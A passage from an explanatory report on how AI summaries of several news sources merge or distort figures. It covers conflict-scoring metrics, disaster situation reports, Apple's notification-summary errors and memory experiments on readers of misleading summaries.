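Lower is better for both scores. In the merged summary of the fire, no article contradicts the first claim. B supports "15 died", while A and C contradict it, so its ratio is 2/3. C supports "52 were injured", while A and B contradict it, so its ratio is also 2/3. Two of the three claims are in conflict, so CS-C is 2/3, and CS-R is (0 + 2/3 + 2/3) ÷ 3 = 4/9.

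This assumes that the labelling model treats the injury counts as comparable. C's 52 covers a broader group than B's 38, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. But under its instructions, the model should label an incompatible quantity as a contradiction, so it would probably do so here.

The next table compares the merged summary with other summaries of the fire. Each summary also contains the undisputed claim that there was a fire.

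| What the summary adds | Claims with a supporting source | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15 died; 52 were injured" | 3 of 3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| "14 died; 52 were injured" | 3 of 3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| "Reports put the dead at 12 to 15; 52 were injured" | 3 of 3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| "Reports put the dead at 12 to 15 and the injured at 38 to 52" | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "One report gives 12 dead, another 15, a third 14" | 4 of 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
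| "27 died" | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A range improves the score because the labelling model must count a source as supporting a claim if the source backs any part of it, and each article's toll lies within the range of 12 to 15. If the summary also gives a range for the injured, both scores fall to zero.

The first two rows have the same scores, although one contains a merged figure and the other matches the latest article. All nine possible pairs of a death toll and an injury count get these scores, because each number has one article that supports it and two that contradict it. ConflictScore therefore shows that the figures are disputed, but not that the summary has combined them wrongly.

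The summary in the fifth row gives every toll, but the program may split its sentence into three claims that each give one number as the toll. If so, the summary scores worse than the merged one, which is a problem for the method. "27 died" gets a perfect CS-C because a claim that no source supports does not count as a conflict, so the score also needs an ordinary check that the sources support each claim.

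### Outdated, false or copied

ConflictScore also does not distinguish an outdated toll from a false one. The labels are the same whether A's figure of 12 was correct in the morning or the reporter mistyped it, and neither formula includes a date. The method gives every source the same weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting sources by reliability, but a reliable agency's morning report can still contain an old number.

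Reprints make this worse. If the program receives five copies of A along with B and C, five sources support the claim "12 died" and two contradict it, a ratio of 2/7. One source supports the corrected toll of 14 and six contradict it, a ratio of 6/7, so CS-R would give the oldest toll a better score.

The instructions for a fact-checking model in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) address both problems. The model must not side with a claim just because repeated or copied passages outnumber the others. It may return the verdict "conflicting" only if nothing in the passages, such as a correction or a later date, resolves the disagreement. Under these rules, C's correction should settle the choice between 14 and 15.

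Following such rules requires working out why the sources disagree, and models still often get this wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a test with 458 search queries, for which experts had labelled the results as agreeing, complementary, divided by opinion, outdated or wrong. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues ran newer models on 406 of the queries in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 70% correct. Eleven "decision models", which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored between 50% and 67%.

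Publication dates had no measurable influence on the decision models' answers, even though the models received them where available. This is worrying for death tolls, where the date is often the best clue. Gemini and the decision models all did poorly on queries involving false sources, but there were only four of these among the 406 queries, too few to interpret.

Knowing the cause of a conflict between sources would help. According to Khatri and colleagues, the original study found that telling a model the correct type of conflict raised the share of appropriate answers by about 24 percentage points.

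### How well the conflict detector works

Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 claims they assembled from five existing datasets. Each claim comes with several passages, and the program has to identify the claims that at least one passage supports and at least one contradicts. There are 1,280 such claims. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labelling model, the program found 90% of these conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real.

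Recall was lowest, at 84%, on the AmbigDocs set. The paper's example is a question about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, for which passages may give different numbers from different dates. Death tolls also change over time, so the lower recall might suggest that such figures are especially hard.

The evidence for this is weak. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built *AmbigDocs* from Wikipedia pages that list different people, places or things with the same name, so its conflicts are mainly about identity. It was also no longer the hardest set when other models did the labelling. GPT-5.4 Mini found 92% of its conflicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 89%, and both found a smaller share on sets with altered passages. ConflictBench has no separate category for figures that changed over time.

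Most of the claims without conflicts are also easier to check than real news would be. In four of the five datasets, they come with one supporting passage and random passages from other questions. A program working with news would have to compare, say, ten articles about the same fire, with figures that differ slightly in date and scope. The fifth dataset, ConflictingQA, uses real web pages about contested questions. On that dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a conflict for 29% of the 79 claims that had none, and Gemini did so for 16%.

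The answer key also contains errors. When the researchers examined 50 of the program's roughly 150 errors, they attributed 28 to wrong labels in the original datasets, including outdated answers. Another 11 involved passages that contradicted themselves. The program's true accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than the published numbers.

Checking every claim against every source is slow because a summary with ten claims from ten articles needs 100 comparisons. Processing ConflictBench with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours, or nearly ten seconds per item.

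### Asking models for balance

The researchers then used ConflictScore to rate reports by three models. They took 100 contested questions from ConflictingQA, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked the models for a three-paragraph report on each question's subject. In one prompt, they asked only for a concise report. In a second, they told the model to be cautious and acknowledge different views. In a third, they added detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed.

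| Model | CS-C, plain prompt | CS-C, request for balance | CS-C, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims in the reports were supported by some sources and contradicted by others, whatever the prompt. The detailed rules even made Qwen3's score worse. CS-R stayed between 0.14 and 0.19.

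The instructions may have changed the writing without improving the score. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules led models to write more sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y". The program then splits these into one-sided claims, as in the fifth row of the factory-fire table. A person might find such a report better balanced, but the researchers did not test this explanation by having people rate the reports.

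The questions were about opinions, not news figures, and the models were small or mid-sized. A request to state both death tolls is more concrete than a request for balance, so models may respond to it differently.

The method was somewhat more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, four models answered two-choice questions from search results and then reconsidered answers in which ConflictScore had found a conflict. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 1.9 points when a prompt only told the models to watch for contradictions. In one case, the feedback led a model to abandon its correct answer that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

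### Disaster reports written from social media posts

In the examples so far, the articles contained the right figure. A summary can also be faithful to sources that lack most of the important numbers. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, October 2026) examined this using situation reports, the dated bulletins in which humanitarian organisations record casualties, needs and aid after a disaster.

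Two DeepSeek models wrote reports from English-language Twitter posts, using up to 400 posts from a single day for each report. Kumar evaluated 261 of these reports and 121 professional ones, covering two hurricanes, a cyclone, an earthquake and a flood. A simple program extracted the numbers from the machine reports, the posts and the official reports of the same day, and looked for exact matches. The three disasters with the most data gave these results:

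| | Cyclone Idai, 2019 | Hurricane Irma, 2017 | Hurricane Maria, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine figures that also appear in the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| Machine figures that also appear in the official report | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Official figures that also appear in the machine report | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official casualty figures that also appear in the machine report | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |

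Most of the numbers would therefore have rightly passed a check against the posts. Kumar inspected 25 of the matches between machine reports and posts, and in 24 the report and the post referred to the same thing. Yet the reports reproduced only 5 to 11% of the official figures. For the two smaller disasters the share was about 21 to 22%, but each had only eight pairs of reports to compare.

A number missing from the official report may still be true, as Kumar points out. Someone may have posted the number of people sheltering in one school, a detail too local for a national bulletin.

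A better model could not have closed most of the gap, because the posts did not contain most of the official figures. The program matched 14 to 20% of official figures to a number in the posts, but 21 of the 25 matches that Kumar inspected were coincidences in which the number referred to something else. The program also missed some figures: 5 of 50 that it had marked as absent were in the posts. Correcting for both errors suggests that the posts contained roughly 11% of official figures, though the samples are small. The posts were a sample of about 77,000 from some 24 million, so many official figures may have circulated on Twitter without reaching the models.

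Kumar did not inspect the matches between machine and official reports in the same way, so some of the 5 to 11% may also be coincidences. The study also did not count merged figures, so if posts from one day contained several death tolls, the results do not show whether a report contains one of them or a combined figure.

The machine reports were also less likely than professional ones to state their own date, issuing organisation and report number. This held for all five disasters and every AI judge. Without a date, a reader cannot tell whether a toll is the latest or whether two reports with different tolls really conflict.

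### Scores for general quality

The machine reports looked complete despite the missing figures. Kumar drew up a list of 15 topics from professional reports on Cyclone Idai, such as casualties, shelter and access, and had AI judges decide whether each report covered a topic fully, partly or not at all. On Idai, one judge gave the best combination of model and prompt 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three judges scored the professional reports higher. Under this measure, a report gets credit for including casualty information whether or not the number is right.

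Researchers often use simpler scores that compare a summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-L measures how many words the two share in the same order, so it is a poor test of whether numbers are correct. If the person wrote "A fire at the factory killed 14 people and injured 52," a summary that changes only 14 to 15 still matches ten of the eleven words and scores 91%. "Fourteen workers died in the blaze, and 52 others were hurt" is correct but scores 27% because it shares only "the", "and" and "52".

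Kumar compared three such scores with completeness on the three main disasters. ROUGE-L had no significant relationship with completeness. BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words, was lower for more complete reports, with correlations between -0.43 and -0.47. This is partly because longer reports tended to be more complete but score lower. On Idai, the correlation weakened from -0.43 to -0.25 once Kumar took length into account. Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked to rate usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility from 1 to 10, gave more complete reports higher ratings on Idai but lower ones on Irma and Maria. None of these relationships with Gemini's ratings was statistically reliable.

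The completeness measure is also imperfect. Only one person, Kumar, checked the AI judges' decisions, and he checked 100 items from a single disaster. Gemini matched his labels on 91 of them, but a different judge scored completeness for Irma and Maria, and it was less reliable, especially on machine-written reports.

A 2026 competition for automatic situation reports still ranked its entries by the average of BERTScore and BLEURT, which also measures similarity to a human-written text. Because BERTScore makes up half of that average, the ranking may favour reports that leave out more of what relief workers need, though Kumar did not test BLEURT.

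## Apple's notification summaries and how their errors were noticed

People mostly noticed the errors in Apple's news summaries by chance, when they saw something on their phones that could not be true, rather than through deliberate checks by researchers or auditors.

The summaries are part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that reached the United Kingdom in December 2024. When notifications pile up on a locked iPhone, the software can replace several of them with one short text, which Apple presents as a way to scan for key details. The model that writes this text runs on the phone and is small for a language model. It has roughly three billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), according to Apple's technical report, which The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* cites.

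A news alert is usually a single headline, so the model has far less text to summarize than in the tests on full articles. A grouped summary gives each alert a few words and separates the items with semicolons. The alerts in a group are often about unrelated events, and most of the best-known errors distort one alert rather than mixing several.

### The original alerts and the summaries

BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* covers the 2024 errors in the table, and BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* covers those of 3 January. The columnist Fowler (2025) reported the 15 January errors, which involved alerts from his newspaper, the *Washington Post*.

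| Date | Item in the summary | What the news organisation had reported | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest | distortion of one alert |
| December 2024 | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione, the suspect in a shooting, had an angry outburst outside court | distortion of one alert |
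| 3 January 2025 | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final | distortion of one alert |
| 3 January 2025 | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | A story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player | wrong name, origin unclear |
| 15 January 2025 | "Pete Hegseth fired" | An Associated Press story that reported no such thing | distortion of one alert |
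| 15 January 2025 | "Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio confirmed" | Both were still awaiting confirmation to the cabinet | distortion, possibly with fusion |

Several of these errors turned a step in a process into its outcome, such as a warrant into an arrest or a semi-final into a title. In the Mangione case, the BBC's alert began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court", and the model seems to have interpreted "shooting" as something he had just done. The other two items in that summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

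Some of the news errors may have been fusions, in which a detail from one alert ends up in a statement about another, but this is hard to confirm. The BBC identified da Silva's story but did not quote the alert. The model may have put Nadal's name into that story from a second alert in the group or, if no alert mentioned him, invented the detail. The item about Bondi and Rubio may combine two alerts, since Fowler writes that the summary misrepresented several separate ones.

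There are clearer examples outside the news. The Verge (2024) described a summary that merged two unrelated notifications, making it look to a user of Apple's Shortcuts app as if no new features were coming. Another summary, of alerts from a home security camera, reported "10 or more people" at an editor's front entrance. The software had probably added up separate detections of far fewer people, which is much the same mistake as counting one fire twice when summarizing several news articles.

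The closest example of a merged figure comes from a receipt for two e-bike rides. The blog post *Notification Summary Miscues* (One Foot Tsunami, 2025) shows an email that listed fares of $1.28 and $1.17 and a total of $2.45. The summary treated the total as a third fare and gave a new total of $5.89, although the three numbers add up to $4.90. Another summary turned an order of $4.27 into one of $427. The blogger knew how many rides he had taken and could open the emails to check.

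### Who noticed, and how quickly

Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative news organisation ProPublica, posted the Netanyahu summary on the social network Bluesky. The BBC could not verify the screenshot but reported it about three weeks later, after the Mangione error had appeared in a summary of the BBC's own alerts. That error came within days of the feature's British launch. The BBC complained to Apple the same week, but did not say in its articles who first saw the error.

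BBC News reported the Littler error the same day. An early version of its report dates the false alert to Friday morning, and the BBC published the story before Littler played the final that evening. Fowler posted the *Washington Post* summary on Bluesky the day he received it. He had been reviewing the software since the previous summer and had already seen it produce a summary in which Donald Trump endorsed Tim Walz for president.

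Most of the people who made these errors public were journalists. Ordinary readers also saw the errors and may have alerted the BBC, but their role is unclear from the published accounts.

Readers could spot these errors with little checking. The arrest of a prime minister would have led every news site, and darts fans knew that the final hadn't started. Anyone who knew that Nadal is Spanish could see that the summary had his nationality wrong.

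Pixel Envy's blog post *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a less obvious error, which the blogger noticed only because he checked his own notifications after reading about the BBC's complaint. One summary said a "vaccine lawyer" was helping to pick health officials, but the original alert was about an anti-vaccine lawyer. The summary reversed the lawyer's position but still sounded like ordinary political news.

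Publishers cannot easily find such errors because they send out a correct alert and never see the summaries that phones generate from it. The BBC noted that most users' summaries are probably unique, because each phone receives a different combination of alerts. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, argued that nobody should use a language model to summarize headlines without human review. But editors could not practically review a separate summary for every phone.

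### Why a wrong death toll would attract less attention

If a phone received three alerts about the hypothetical factory fire and displayed "Factory fire kills 15, injures 52", few readers would already know the toll. Readers who saw 14 deaths reported the next day would assume that officials had revised the number, as they often do. By contrast, anyone could confirm that Mangione was alive and in custody.

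People also have less reason to complain about a false toll, because it does not put an embarrassing claim about a famous person next to a broadcaster's logo. A screenshot of it would hardly spread on social media. Readers who open the alerts might still miss the error, since both numbers appear there.

None of the errors that the BBC and Fowler describe is a wrong casualty figure. Errors of that kind may have been rare, or nobody may have noticed them. Experiments on what readers remember and check would be a better way to find out than complaints.

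Plausible errors can last longer than a day. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a *New York Times* article with an invented quotation attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. According to the newspaper's note, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. In it, he called members of parliament who switched parties "turncoats", a word he had not used. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks after publication.

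The same list includes Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports for his blog. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC went through 53 posts and found quotations he could not verify in 15 of them. Vandermeersch admitted that he had trusted the summaries and put words into people's mouths. He had noticed the problem in two posts months earlier but had not corrected them. In both cases, the errors were in quotations rather than figures, and people rather than a news app published them, but the false text was similarly believable.

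### Why complaints do not give an error rate

Public complaints cannot establish the error rate of Apple's notification summaries because they do not show how many summaries were false or how many were produced in total. A false summary becomes public only if the recipient notices the error, saves a screenshot and reaches an audience. Ten public cases would imply 100 errors if one false summary in ten became public, but 100,000 errors if only one in 10,000 did.

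Users could also report a bad summary to Apple, but when the BBC's articles were published, the company had not said how many reports it had received. Futurism's *Poisoned Apple* claimed that the feature was pushing false information to millions of users. The screenshots don't support that number. Millions of people may have had access to the feature, but nobody outside Apple could know how many received a false summary.

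Publicity also affects how many errors are reported. After the BBC complained, people began to check their notifications, as the Pixel Envy post shows, so a rise in complaints doesn't necessarily mean a rise in errors.

### What Apple changed

Apple declined to comment on the BBC's complaint in December. It first responded formally on 6 January 2025, promising an update to make clearer which notifications were AI summaries. In BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, Vincent Berthier of the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders objected that this only transferred responsibility to users, who would have to check whether the information was true. The Mangione headline would still have been false even with a label telling readers that it came from Apple.

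On 16 January, about a month after the complaint, Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 that switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. Summaries for other apps continued, but they now appeared in italics with a clearer warning about errors. Users could also turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen.

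News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and were released to the public that autumn. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could turn them on or off for each category of app, and that Apple said it had improved them. Anyone who switched them on for news saw a warning in red that made users responsible for checking the summaries, which Berthier had not wanted. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

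There are some signs of improvement. A month after the public release of iOS 26, Ryan Christoffel wrote in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* that he had found no reports of new controversies. He used to see about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps and could not recall any since the feature's return. One error a week would be an error rate of 0.7% if he received 20 summaries a day, but he did not say how many he received, and he could count only the errors he noticed. Earlier, during the test phase, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* had included an example it described as somewhere between funny and confusing.

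A more systematic test suggests that the underlying model still added things. For *On-Device Foundational Biases*, published in February 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics ran texts through Apple's model using the interface that Apple offers to app developers. In 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time. The rate for news is probably lower, because news alerts are rarely written to be ambiguous. But the group knew how many summaries it had tested, so it could calculate an error rate, which is impossible from a collection of screenshots alone.

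Apple has since moved to newer models. *Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (Lane, 2026), a post on the blog of the notification company Courier, describes a third generation of on-device models, which Apple announced in June 2026 for release with iOS 27 in September. Lane calls them a real step up, but she wrote before the release and gave no error rate. Apple's guide to visionOS 27, the 2026 software for its headset, still lists notification summaries as a feature.

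### Headlines and podcasts made from several articles

Google's Discover feed, which suggests articles to smartphone users, comes closer to multi-document summarization than Apple's feature does. Google's *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content in Search* (2025) announced short AI previews of topics that several publishers had covered. The model also writes a headline for each topic. Android Authority reported that some of these headlines were confusing or wrong, and that each one linked to a story from an outlet that had neither written nor approved the headline. Columbia Journalism Review cites one false headline, which said that the United States had reversed its ban on foreign drones.

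Journalists again did much to make the errors public. A reporter at The Verge had used the feature and described its headlines, some of which had also begun to arrive as push notifications. Google replied that a headline "reflects information across a range of sites" and that the feature did well on user satisfaction. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, though, because readers who never learn that a headline was wrong have no reason to rate it lower.

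In December 2025, the *Washington Post* launched personalised podcasts in which AI hosts present a selection of its articles. Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that staff had found misattributed and invented quotations less than 48 hours after the release. Some episodes also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Staff could notice such errors more easily than most listeners because they knew the original articles.

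The newspaper knew about the problems before the launch. According to Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests. Testers had to fail any script they weren't sure was fit to publish, so these numbers are not rates of factual error. The product team recommended going ahead and labelling the podcasts as a work in progress. NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized* (2025) reports that a note in the app advises listeners to check the podcast against its source material.

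## What readers notice: a memory experiment and evidence on checking

Complaints about Apple's summaries reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. In an experiment, the researchers know which details are wrong, so they can also see what readers miss. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) put one wrong detail into a summary of an event that people had watched, then tested whether the viewers would later get that detail wrong.

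### One wrong road sign

The participants were adults in the United States. In the first session, each watched one of two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian. The clips are nearly identical, but one has a stop sign at the junction and the other has a yield sign (a give-way sign in Britain).

Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary of the clip that named either the right sign or the wrong one. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. In fact, every summary was a version of a ChatGPT text in which the researchers had chosen which sign to name. The participants then answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two answers to choose from. One question was about which sign the car had approached.

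Of the 360 people who started, 331 finished both sessions and 328 passed the attention checks. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian article *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, gives these results:

| Group or question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sign, after an accurate summary | 83.6% |
| Sign, after a misleading summary | 44.8% |
| – told that an AI wrote it | 46.3% |
| – told that a person wrote it | 43.4% |
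| Average on the 11 other questions | 91.4% |

The odds of a correct answer about the sign were roughly six times as high after an accurate summary. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). People whose summary named the wrong sign did no better than guessing. Participants still remembered the clip, since 96.6% of them knew that the crash happened in daylight, which the summary did not mention.

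Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes the two main percentages as recall of "key scene details", but both come from the single question about the sign.

The wrong sign probably did less damage than the gap suggests. Everyone read a summary that named one of the two signs, so the accurate version may have reminded people of a sign they would otherwise have forgotten. A third group, whose summary left out the sign, would have shown how much of the gap came from the reminder and how much from the error.

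The timing may also have made the effect stronger, because Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary and took the test in the same session. Their experiment follows a 1978 series in which Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car accident and then gave some of them false information about the road sign. According to SmarterArticles, the false information misled people more when it came just before the memory test than when it came right after the slides.

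A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the summary replaced a memory. Some people may have paid no attention to the sign and relied on the text for that detail. Either way, people reading the news repeat the wrong detail as something they know.

Sim and colleagues measured memory and did not ask people to look for mistakes. But anyone who realised that the summary named the wrong sign would presumably have answered correctly, so their result suggests that at most about 45% noticed. The true share is probably lower, since people who guess between two answers are right half the time.

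### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI had written the misleading summary made no significant difference. The 2.9-point gap in the table favours the label, but if the four groups were about equal in size, each had only about 80 people, and chance could shift the difference by about 15 points in either direction. Neuroscience News concludes that the label gave no protection at all. That conclusion is too strong, because a modest benefit is still possible even though the results rule out a large one.

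The researchers also found no significant link between the effect and how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots. Khusainov rightly cautions that this does not prove attitudes never matter.

A label that names the author is weaker than a warning that the text may be wrong. No separate group in the experiment received such a warning, so the experiment does not show whether a notice like the red one on Apple's news summaries would help.

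People may also overlook the label in ordinary use. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that about 20% of people were wrong when asked whether the search page they had just seen contained an AI summary. Some missed a summary that was there, and others remembered one that was not. The label was in fairly small type, and the researchers suggest that people who know little about AI may not have recognised the text as machine-written.

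### Twenty summaries, all with errors

In a separate test, Sim and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise the same two clips five times. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors.

Omissions counted as errors and were the most common kind. The average summary left out 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed in advance. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Thirteen got at least one central detail wrong, and 12 added something that was not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. One summary stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

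The prompt required at least 300 words on 25 seconds of film, which may have encouraged padding, as the word limit did in Belem and colleagues' trial. But the length requirement can't explain why the collision is missing, because there was plenty of room for it.

These numbers are weak evidence about summaries of news articles. The models had to work out what happened from video, while a program that summarizes articles receives written descriptions of the events. The test also covered only two clips and one prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from an older generation.

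The results from the two halves of the study also can't be combined to estimate how often the models' errors distort readers' memories. In the memory experiment, the researchers themselves put the wrong sign into one of the better ChatGPT summaries. Nobody tested how the models' own errors affected memory, and some might have had the opposite effect. For example, a person who has watched a car knock down a pedestrian may well distrust a summary in which the pedestrian stays off the road.

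### From a crash video to a news story

A reader of a summary about the hypothetical factory fire was not at the factory, so they have no memory that "15 dead and 52 injured" could distort, and none that could make them doubt it. If fewer than half of the people who had watched an event noticed a wrong detail, we can infer that the share is probably much smaller among people who know the event only from the summary.

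The experiment more closely matches the situation of someone who reads an article in the morning and an AI summary in the evening. Several researchers have tested this order with text instead of film.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and tested the effect of an AI-generated police report on the same incident 24 hours later. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same team reports that errors in such reports can distort what people remember and how they judge the incident. Two safeguards gave partial protection, one of which was having people actively review the report. Together with the crash experiment, this suggests that giving readers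 something to do with a text may help more than telling them who wrote it, but nobody compared the two directly in these experiments.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how well people remember an article. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, participants read the article, then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. The summary and the chatbot each had an honest and a misleading version. Participants then answered 15 questions, five of them about the false details. The misleading chatbot led to more false memories and fewer correct ones.

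That result may not apply equally to summaries. A chatbot can return to a false detail several times and respond to what the person writes, while a summary usually states it once. The sample was also small, with 180 people across five conditions, or about 36 in each if the groups were equal. An older experiment, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), also involved conversation. Participants who were asked misleading questions about a crime video by a chatbot formed about three times as many false memories as a control group.

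The layout of a summary might matter too. In a master's thesis, Pinzauti and Profeti (2026) had 36 people read short explanatory articles with AI summaries, which were either paragraphs or bullet points. The summaries helped people recognise what the articles had covered, but the bulleted ones also led them to accept more false statements. The sample is too small for this to be more than a hint, but news digests often use bullets, so the finding deserves a larger test.

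Each of these experiments started from a single account, such as one clip or article, so none could include a merged figure, which needs at least two sources that disagree. People may also remember a death toll differently from a road sign. Participants chose between two signs shown on the answer sheet, but someone who reads "15 dead" may later remember "about a dozen", which is roughly right for all three articles about the fire. Whether a merged figure leaves a more lasting false impression than an outdated one is untested.

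### Looking for errors on purpose

People asked to find errors should catch more of them than people who are just reading, and how many more depends on whether they know what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged AI answers to scholarly questions, first without guidance and then with a structured list of error types.

Without the list, the experts rarely caught invented details in citations, even though this is the best-known kind of AI error. When they did, it was by chance, as when one expert noticed that a reference got the expert's own name wrong. Once they had the list, they reported some types of hallucination more often than almost any other error. Practice may explain part of this change, because they had already completed one round by then.

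The models also invented numbers, including performance results and percentage differences that the source documents did not support. Some wrong explanations were internally consistent, and the researchers thought they could seem credible to anyone outside the field. "15 dead and 52 injured" is the same sort of error because it is also internally consistent.

People miss a lot even when they know what to look for and have the sources in front of them. Three researchers working on GlobeSumm, for example, overlooked conflicts between pairs of articles.

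Published figures on detection rates, false alarms and checking times for readers of AI news summaries are hard to find. All three are needed to judge whether a way of checking works. Suppose a summary has 20 sentences, two of which are wrong, and a reader marks six as suspicious, including both wrong ones. The detection rate is 2/2, or 100%, but the false-alarm rate is 4/18, or 22%, and four of the six marks are mistaken. A stern warning could have a similar effect, raising the detection rate by making readers suspicious of everything without helping them work out whether, for example, 14 or 15 people died.

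Checking time matters too, because no ordinary reader will spend hours on one answer, as some journalists in the broadcasters' study did.

Experiments on trust in AI often can't show whether people would look something up, because the researchers exclude those who do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 486 psychology students answered questions with an AI assistant's help. In the last trial, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had been confident of answering correctly. The researchers excluded 17 students who reported consulting outside sources. That makes sense when the aim is to isolate the assistant's influence, but the result then describes people without access to the articles, whereas readers of a news summary usually have links to them.

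### Whether readers open the sources

Links help only readers who open them. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, had the polling company Ipsos survey 1,000 people in the United Kingdom about this. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports the share who said they would click at least one link to a media source:

| Where the answer appears | Would click at least one media link |
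|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26% |
| Google search with an AI Overview | 34% |
| Google's AI Mode | 37% |

These are stated intentions. The subheading of Reeves's Press Gazette article refers to what users say they do, while the text describes what they say they *would* do. People may overestimate either, since they are thinking about links when they answer a survey about them, but not when they glance at the news. The AOP also has an interest in the subject, because its members lose money when readers stay on the AI company's page.

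Reeves's evidence of actual behaviour is that visits to premium UK publishers through links from other sites fell by 7.1% on average in the first half of 2025, with wide variation between topics. The fall is consistent with fewer people opening sources, but it can't show how many readers of a particular summary opened one, or whether they wanted to check a number or read the rest of the story. To find out whether readers verify a death toll, researchers would need to record which links people opened from which summary, and what they then looked at.

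What people report can differ greatly from what they do. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews ranked the summaries below the reviews, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it that way. Some were swayed by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

The finding fits the crash experiment, where trust in AI made no significant difference, although choosing something based on reviews is different from believing a casualty figure. In both cases, being sceptical did not reliably protect people. *First Impressions* argues that measures designed to make users more sceptical may miss the problem, because users are already sceptical and do not realise how much the summary has shaped their judgement.

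A citation can also affect readers who never open it. In the AOP survey, trust in an answer depended heavily on how much people trusted the news brand it cited. Trust in the answer was more than 90% when they completely trusted the brand, about 25% when they were neutral and about 10% when they completely distrusted it (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*).

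Judging an answer by its source is sensible as long as the answer reproduces the source correctly, but it misleads readers when the answer merges figures from different sources. A summary that credits "15 dead and 52 injured" to two respected news organisations would gain credibility from both, although neither reported that pair of numbers.

### Trust in summaries and blame for errors

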